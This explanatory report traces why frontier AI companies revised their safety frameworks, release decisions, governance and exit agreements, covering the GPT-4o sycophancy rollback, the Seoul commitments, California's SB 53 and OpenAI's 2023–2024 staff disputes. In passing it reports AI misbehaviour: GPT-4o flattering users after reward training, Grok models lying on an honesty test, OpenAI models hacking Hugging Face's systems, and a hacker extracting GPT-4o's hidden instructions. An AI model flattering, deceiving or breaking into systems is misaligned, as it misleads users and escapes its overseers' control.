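# What Has Caused Frontier AI Companies to Change Their Safety Commitments

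## What counts as a safety commitment, and how to tell why one changed

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company about how it will test, secure, release, govern or restrict the use of its models. The best-known promises come from five developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. Most of these promises are voluntary, so the companies can change them. Anthropic issued nine versions of its main safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026. People disagree about why the companies make these changes. Governments, courts, journalists, employees and rivals all put pressure on them, sometimes in the same month, and the companies usually give their own reasons.

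### Four kinds of commitment

Companies make their most detailed promises in safety frameworks, their published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. For example, in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises not to release a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon until it has built safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

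A release decision is a choice to launch, delay, restrict or withdraw a model or feature. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of shipping it because it flattered users. Companies keep or break promises through release decisions, though the decisions are not strictly promises themselves.

Corporate governance covers who controls a company and what duties they have. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by that state's chief legal officer, OpenAI set up an arm with capped investor profits in 2019, proposed in December 2024 to lift the caps, and completed the restructuring in October 2025. (A complaint is one side's case, though these dates are the less contentious part of it.)

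Usage rules set out what customers may do with a model. In 2021, OpenAI banned developers from using its technology for "adult content" after its staff argued about Replika, an app whose users were falling in love with its chatbots. Four years later, the company announced that it would allow erotic conversations for adults (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times).

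### How a safety framework works

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Staff test models for these capabilities during development and before release. They compare the results with two thresholds, High and Critical, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards.

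In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for instance, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if, given tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. For a High model, OpenAI must have security controls during development and protections against misuse before outside release. For a Critical model, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. If OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards for that level, it must "halt further development". The company's leadership can accept or reject recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

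OpenAI first used the Critical level in practice on 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that some Astra training already met the company's new security requirements, while "a significant number of workloads" stayed paused until they did. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with added monitoring and security, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. The threshold did stop some work, but the halt applies only until OpenAI itself specifies a Critical standard.

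Other companies' frameworks have the same basic structure but differ in how firmly they commit the company. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies, which published them partly because of government summits and, later, laws. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting release, and eight set conditions for halting development. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had both kinds of halting condition, while xAI had only the one for release. The firmness of a commitment also depends on its verbs. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" of a model past its critical threshold if it cannot reduce the risk, whereas xAI described procedures that it "may utilize".

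Until February 2026, when the company replaced it, Anthropic's framework contained a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

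### Five tests of why a commitment changed

Suppose a company changes one of these promises a month after a lawsuit. The lawsuit is the trigger, the particular event that someone proposes as the cause, and litigation is the lever, the kind of outside pressure involved. Five questions help to decide whether the trigger contributed to the change.

1. Did the change follow the pressure, and was it already planned?
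2. What reason did the company give?
3. Do internal documents, court records or accounts from employees agree with that reason?
4. Did companies that escaped the pressure make the same change?
5. Did the change last until December 2026?

Timing is the easiest evidence to check but also the weakest, because companies revise these documents so often. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, never more than 43 days apart. Any open letter, protest or hearing in those months therefore came within about six weeks of a revision, whether or not anyone at Anthropic had noticed it. Google DeepMind (2025) updated its framework in September 2025 and added a new tier of capability levels in April 2026. Timing is stronger evidence when the change is unusual for the company and nobody can find an earlier plan for it.

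A company's stated reason for a change is most credible when it embarrasses the company. Internal records are better evidence still, because the people who wrote them usually did not know how the company would later want to explain the change. Comparing companies helps avoid mistaking a shared cause for one specific to a single company. If one company changed a commitment after being sued, and a rival that faced no lawsuit made the same change at about the same time, the cause was probably something that affected both, such as a new technical result or a shared worry about regulation.

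The last question is more about what a commitment was worth than why it changed. A commitment that disappears once attention moves on may only ever have been a response to that attention. But companies can drop commitments for many other reasons, so durability should be judged separately from cause.

The first four questions yield three grades of evidence:

- Evidence is strong when the change followed the trigger, no earlier plan for it has come to light, and internal records, court documents or consistent accounts from employees connect the two. If comparable companies escaped the pressure, they did not make the same change.
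- Evidence is moderate when the order fits and either the company or credible reporting names the pressure, but there is a real gap. The change may have been partly under way, another pressure may have arrived at the same time, or no inside account may exist.
- Evidence is weak when it consists of the order of events alone, or of a company's unsupported word, or when companies that faced no such pressure changed in the same way.

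### Where the tests mislead

Pressures tend to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. When OpenAI slowed part of its training in the summer of 2026, it cited both Astra's possible arrival at the Critical threshold and a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by another unreleased OpenAI model. It said "rapid progress in our internal research" added urgency. Outsiders can't tell from that statement how much each of the three contributed. Sometimes a pressure also affects every major developer, leaving none to compare against. For example, a group of US state attorneys general sent one letter about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree, to thirteen companies, including all five big developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI).

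Companies also have an interest in which cause the public believes, because foresight looks better than compulsion. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stressed to reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. That may well be true, but OpenAI would want people to believe it either way, so the statement is weak evidence. Anthropic's announcement of its February 2026 policy is a milder case. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way "to reinforce what has worked well to date" and to improve the rest, which is an odd way to introduce a document without the old pause commitment. The opening of the announcement omits the competitive reason, which Anthropic gives in the policy itself. It explains there that one developer pausing while others carried on could leave the world less safe, and that this had not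 yet happened.

Unannounced changes are another problem, because outsiders can't date them. Anthropic keeps a public list of its policy's versions with the edits marked, so outsiders can check the wording line by line. Few product changes are documented this way. During the GPT-4o episode, Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its hidden instructions and to have compared them with the later ones. That is an unreliable way to learn what a company has changed. Internal practice is even harder to see, and a company may have tightened or relaxed it months before the event later credited with the change.

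Selection bias may be the most serious problem. Someone who starts from a list of changes and looks backwards for a cause will nearly always find one, because some group is always campaigning. This method leaves out the letters and boycotts that companies ignored, so every kind of pressure looks effective. The only remedy is to count how often each kind of pressure occurred and how often nothing followed.

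### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began shipping the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the praise, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about a day.

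OpenAI explained the technical cause on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In this stage of training, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of agreement, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but small-scale trials with users looked good, and OpenAI launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

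OpenAI then promised to change how it launches models. It would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the metrics looked good. It would also test for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates, which it had failed to do this time.

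Public complaints appear to have caused the withdrawal, and the evidence is strong. The complaints came first, and a company would not plan to withdraw a product three days after launch. OpenAI attributed the decision to early usage and "internal signals, including user feedback", and in its first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it thanked everyone who had spoken up. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe the same sequence from inside the company, including an improvised war room on the Monday. OpenAI had overruled its testers' doubts before launch, and only the public reaction was new by Sunday. This weakens the objection that the company's own monitoring would have caught the problem without the complaints. The interviews are still weaker evidence than messages written that weekend would be, because they were given months later,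 some with the company's approval. Comparison with other companies does not help much, because no rival had shipped the same update.

OpenAI also left out part of what it found in the trial. It wrote that users seemed to like the model, which was the more flattering half of the finding. Four employees told the reporters that those users were also more likely to come back to it daily, which had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

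The evidence that the failure caused the new launch process is only moderate. OpenAI linked the two directly, and employees agreed that the main lesson was an urgent need for sycophancy tests. But work on such tests had already begun, so the failure seems to have sped up the change more than started it. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022 without a comparable embarrassment, which suggests that companies can develop these tests for other reasons.

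A third change was in how much OpenAI disclosed. On 30 April, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison called the first post "relatively thin" and mentioned that several journalists were already looking into the story (Willison 2025). OpenAI published the long explanation two days later, and Willison was delighted with it. The criticism may have prompted the fuller account, but OpenAI may equally have needed the extra days to find out what had gone wrong. The order of events is only weak evidence that the criticism made a difference, and there is no other evidence to go on.

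It is harder to say whether any of this lasted. OpenAI described the restored model as "more balanced", but its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was one of them. Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI did not introduce a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August. That October it added tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with users in mental distress, both closely related to sycophancy. It was still running emotional-reliance tests in 2026, on GPT-5.5 Instant and, for users under 18, on Astra in September. It is less clear how much weight OpenAI would give a bad score. For GPT-5.5 Instant, it reported some decline on the emotional-reliance test, judged the decline statistically insignificant,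 and promised to keep monitoring after launch.

Commercial pressure, meanwhile, worked against the tests. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Legal pressure was also growing. The parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, and eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reported that in June 2026 a group of states demanded records on ChatGPT's sycophancy, among other things. By then OpenAI had much stronger reasons to keep testing than a weekend of complaints about flattery in April 2025, so we can't credit those complaints for the tests' survival.

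## Government summits and laws that led companies to publish safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and by March 2025 twelve companies had one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before any government had set a deadline. Most of the other nine were keeping a promise they had made to governments at a summit in Seoul. California, New York and the European Union have since turned much of that promise into law, but companies still decide most of what their frameworks contain.

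### The first three frameworks

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models for security risks before release, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and report publicly on what significant new models could do. They did not promise to set thresholds or to stop if a model reached one, so these commitments explain little about the safety frameworks that followed.

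METR proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to try it. That explains Anthropic's timing better than government pressure does. But by then the British government was preparing an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park for 1 and 2 November, and it asked leading developers to publish their safety policies beforehand. OpenAI announced on 26 October that it was developing a framework, and published it in December. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. Both companies had reason to want something to show ministers, but the dates alone are weak evidence that they published sooner because of the summits.

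Companies were slower to keep a more direct promise from Bletchley. Four major developers agreed there to open their models to testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. Outsiders can check a published framework much more easily than private access to a model, which may be why companies did better at keeping the next summit's promise to publish frameworks.

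### The Seoul deadline

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. "In the extreme", signatories would not develop or release a model at all. They could change their approach later if they told the public and gave reasons.

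Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI published their safety frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Ten of the twelve companies on METR's March 2025 list were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, signed later. IBM and Samsung had published similar documents. METR named no such document from the remaining four original signatories: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

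There is moderate evidence that the deadline caused this burst of publishing. Six companies are unlikely to have finished in the same month by chance, and every company on METR's list had signed the Seoul commitments (although METR may not have looked far beyond the signatories). But the companies chose to sign, and one that already planned to write a framework gave up little by promising to. No public internal records show how many companies already had such plans.

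The deadline led companies to publish frameworks, but not always with the required contents. In March 2025, four of the twelve frameworks (those of Cohere, Magic, Nvidia and xAI) had no condition for halting a release, although the Seoul text required one. Of the nine later frameworks, only Microsoft's and G42's had all nine elements that METR looks for. The three early frameworks also had all nine, but METR had based its list on them.

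### xAI's draft and final version

xAI met the deadline with a draft. It described thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to make its models safer, and Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, says it consisted largely of placeholders. xAI said in the draft that it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that date in May and published the final version on 20 August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline.

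The final version was better in some ways. METR's December 2025 table shows that xAI had added a condition for halting a release and some arrangements for accountability since the March table. But METR no longer credited xAI with stating when or how often it would run its tests.

Under its new halting condition, xAI would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that about a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

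The Seoul deadline probably explains the draft, since xAI had published no framework before it. The cause of the final version is less clear. The Midas Project publicised in May that xAI had missed its date for the final version, but xAI didn't publish it for another three months. At the end of July, xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which requires a framework, and it published the final version three weeks later. The European deadline therefore seems the likelier cause, although the only evidence is the order of events.

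### Google's late documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limitations. It called the release experimental and published a card on 16 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), had examined the model. It confirmed that the institute had received access only after the release.

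The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before releasing a model and to be open about how they did it, but they set no date for publishing the results. They also agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Google could therefore fall well short of what the parliamentarians expected and still deny a breach.

Google published the card four months before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused its publication. Complaints from journalists and researchers in the weeks before publication may have hurried Google, or Google may simply have been finishing the document. The evidence for either explanation is weak. There is also little sign that the letter changed what Google did next, since the company was in a similar dispute about another model by February 2026.

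### From pledges to laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A year later he signed a narrower one, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and not make materially false statements about following it.

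SB 53 also addresses the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments no later than the day they release a new or substantially modified model. A company that called a release experimental would be exempt only if it was giving outsiders the model mainly so that they could develop or evaluate it.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely tracks California's law, as the title of Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) suggests. National Law Review's *New York's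 RAISE Act* (2026) reports that legislators also agreed to lower the penalties. A new office in the state's financial regulator will be able to write further rules. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law.

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025.

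| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| What a company must publish | Its framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each major release | Much the same as in California | A summary of its framework where this helps to reduce risk; the EU's AI Office receives the full text |
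| Must it follow its own text? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed |
| When it changes the text | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | The same | Record what changed and why, and send the AI Office the new version within five business days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

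OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to show in some other way that it does.

### What companies changed to comply

Anthropic made the clearest change. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its older, more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The evidence that the law caused this is strong, because Anthropic presented the new document as its response to the law and had no other obvious use for it.

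Gallagher calls the compliance document significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. This is an awkward result for supporters of SB 53, who included Anthropic. A more sympathetic explanation is that a company can be more ambitious in a document that a prosecutor can't enforce. In either case, the law made only Anthropic's weaker document binding.

The EU code may have influenced Google's framework, but the public evidence for this is weak. The code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess, and Google added that category in September 2025, two months after the code appeared. OpenAI signed the same code but made no such change. It had dropped persuasion, a closely related category, in April 2025, and METR's December comparison shows that it had not restored it. OpenAI might cover the subject in the documents it sends to the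 EU, but the public can't see those.

RAISE does not take effect until January 2027, so it has had less chance to change companies' safety frameworks. Companies that already comply with SB 53 will probably have little to rewrite.

### How a company can obey the law and still weaken its framework

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, security and outside assessment, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. Suppose a company's framework says it will not release a model above a certain threshold without a particular safeguard. California can fine the company if it releases the model anyway. But if the company first deletes that sentence and publishes the new version with a justification, the release does not violate the framework. No official has to approve the justification, and the law sets no standard for it.

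SB 53 did not prohibit Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment in February 2026. The commitment was in Anthropic's voluntary policy rather than its compliance document, so even the duty to publish a justification may not have applied.

The law makes some kinds of backsliding harder. A company now risks a penalty if it quietly ignores its framework or makes false claims about following it, and if it openly weakens the framework, it has to explain why. But lawyers may respond by removing any commitment specific enough to break. Anthropic's two documents suggest that this has already begun, though they are evidence from only one company.

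Defenders of SB 53 think this flexibility is worth its drawbacks. Dean Ball, a policy analyst now at OpenAI, has argued that AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards and that technologists should take the lead. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before governments commit to stricter rules, with companies designing their own practices and public bodies checking what they say. Singer and colleagues concede that California has not yet settled basic matters such as how detailed a framework should be.

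Gallagher agrees that politicians should not write the technical standards, but thinks companies should not either. She points to accounting, where an independent board writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. Ball's argument seems sound for the first version of a framework, when the company knows far more than the state, but it is less convincing as a reason to let the company lower its standards later without permission.

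The EU code is firmer on this point. Signatories must keep their frameworks at least up to the state of the art, and one measure that METR quotes requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. A signatory that deleted its thresholds would therefore break the code. It is unknown how strictly the AI Office will interpret "state of the art", and the standard might require little if every developer weakened its framework at once.

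### Alleged breaches and enforcement

The Midas Project made its first major complaint under SB 53 in February 2026, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as High in cybersecurity, and Midas argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI admitted in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability.

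Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. OpenAI's position also has a legal weakness, because SB 53 excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but not a company's failure to follow its framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it believed it was complying with the law. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

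Midas challenged Google in the same month. On 12 February, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it, then added that further tests by Google had confirmed its safety. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that users had been running the new model all along. This is plausible, but Google has not confirmed it.

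In September 2026 Midas accused OpenAI again, this time over Astra. Midas said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). None of these complaints had led to a publicly announced penalty under SB 53 by early December.

The law's incident-reporting requirement is also narrow. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Companies must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in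 damage. They must report a model that deceives its developer only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges among other things that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified.

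The size of the fines probably does not explain why Attorney General Bonta sued under older laws instead of SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. But SB 53 lets him seek only fines, while the older laws also let him ask a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits. If he wins such an order, OpenAI will not be able to revise it by publishing a new version, as it can with its safety framework.

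## Staff departures, press reports and OpenAI's exit agreements, 2023–2024

In 2023 and 2024, before any of these laws applied to OpenAI, some of the strongest pressure on the company came from its own employees. In November 2023, they helped bring back the chief executive the board had dismissed. Six months later, they and a reporter at Vox got OpenAI to drop exit agreements that had kept former staff quiet. They were much less successful at getting the company to keep a promise about safety research.

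### The November 2023 staff letter

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, accusing him of not being "consistently candid in his communications" with it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit that evening. A nonprofit controlled the company, and Altman had pointed to its board as a safeguard against his own power, telling Bloomberg earlier that year that it was "important" that the board could fire him.

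By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the remaining directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Their threat put their income at less risk than usual because they could go to Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and had just announced a new subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reports that the signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs there for everyone.

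They also stood to lose money if Altman did not return. The investment firm Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, but had not yet paid. Fortune (2023) reported that the sale was unlikely to go ahead without him. It also reported that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the letter, so the staff may not have organized the revolt entirely on their own.

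Altman returned within days, and the share sale went through in February 2024 at the $86 billion valuation. OpenAI replaced three of the four directors who had voted to remove him, according to a letter to Altman from members of Congress Warren and Trahan (2024). The evidence that the staff letter caused his return is moderate. The staff's threat was extraordinary and the board gave way soon afterwards, but investors were pressing for the same result. The employees' motives are also unclear. Many may have been loyal to Altman, worried about their shares, or angry that the board would not explain itself.

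The signatories weakened an important safety commitment, although they were not asking for a change in safety policy. The board still had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but any future director would know that the staff and investors could probably reverse a dismissal. The new board commissioned an independent investigation into the allegations against Altman. According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker article, the investigation never resulted in a written report.

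### The exit agreements, May 2024

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on Monday 13 May 2024. By Wednesday morning it had lost Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two leaders of its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman and then publicly regretted it. Hetzner (2024) reports in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* that Sutskever announced his departure first and Leike followed within hours. Leike's message said only "I resigned," while Sutskever's was friendly.

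On Friday 17 May, Leike gave his reasons for leaving, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power (Goldman, 2024). The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team (Goldman, 2024).

Also that Friday, Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), which explained why so few former employees were talking. Piper had seen an exit agreement that barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in how OpenAI would handle very advanced AI, said he had given up his shares rather than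 sign.

OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign. When Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, the spokesperson said, "This statement reflects reality." On Saturday Altman apologised on X, saying he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI was already rewriting its exit documents. He said former employees could contact him to have their agreements fixed, but he did not offer a general release.

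On Wednesday 22 May Vox published leaked documents that made Altman's account harder to believe. In April 2023 he had signed incorporation papers for OpenAI's holding company that contained several clauses letting the company take back equity or stop people from selling it. Departing staff had 60 days to sign a release or lose their shares. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his shares and told him instead that he would not be able to sell them.

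Altman and other executives answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting that day. OpenAI then announced that it was removing non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, from its standard exit paperwork. On 23 May it wrote to former employees to release them from the clauses they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release covered most of them. It excluded mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee.

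There is strong evidence that Vox's reporting caused the release. OpenAI had used the equity provision since 2019 and dropped it within six days of the first article. It also gave an embarrassing explanation, saying it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, so a correction may already have been coming. But OpenAI had sent at least one of the emails insisting on the seven-day deadline that spring, and no public record shows a plan to release former staff before the article appeared.

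It's harder to divide the credit between the press and the employees. Piper depended on people who leaked documents or gave up money to speak, but her sources said her first article caused a "firestorm" inside OpenAI, where many employees were learning that their shares were less secure than they had thought.

### What followed between June and October

Former employees still had reason to worry about their shares. Because OpenAI is private, they could normally sell only in the occasional sales it arranged. OpenAI had told Vox in May that former employees could sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". But according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024), they usually had to wait months longer than current staff. In at least two sales, they could sell only $2 million of shares each, compared with $10 million for current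 employees.

OpenAI changed these rules in June, about a week after that report. It gave both groups the same limit, admitted former staff who worked for competitors, and promised not to force anyone to sell their shares back (CNBC, *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies*, 2024). Current employees would still come first if sellers offered more shares than investors wanted. There is only moderate evidence that the reporting and the staff's complaints caused the change, since OpenAI gave no public reason. The new rules applied to the next share sale in late 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

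On 4 June, a group of current and former OpenAI workers published the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked AI companies to let employees raise safety concerns internally and publicly without fear of retaliation (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). OpenAI has met only part of this demand. It now protects staff who report concerns internally or to government agencies, but its confidentiality agreements still forbid them to reveal trade secrets to anyone else.

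Also in June, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had no exemption for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers. The Washington Post reported that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but that it was unclear whether the agency had opened an investigation.

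In July OpenAI updated its documents and wrote to staff again. The complaint may have prompted this, but senators were also questioning the company by then. Senator Chuck Grassley's staff asked OpenAI for records on 19 July and again ten days later (Grassley 2024), and five other senators sent twelve questions on 22 July. The evidence for any one of these causes is weak because it rests only on the order of events.

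OpenAI also changed how its board oversees safety. At the end of May it had created a Safety and Security Committee with Altman among its leaders, and critics complained that the company was policing itself. In September Altman left the committee, which gained the power to delay a launch until safety concerns were resolved (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). The criticism probably contributed to these changes, and one of the five senators' questions was about independent experts on the committee, but no internal account links either to the decision. The committee still existed in 2026.

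The last change of the year came in October, when OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. Part of the system predated the scandal, since OpenAI had opened an anonymous reporting line in March or April 2024 (it has given both dates), before Vox's first article. But there is moderate evidence that the scandal led OpenAI to publish the policy, because no rival had faced similar revelations and none had published a policy. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) was narrow. Under AI safety, it listed only violations of laws, regulations or company policies, so it did not clearly cover an employee who saw a danger that broke no rule.

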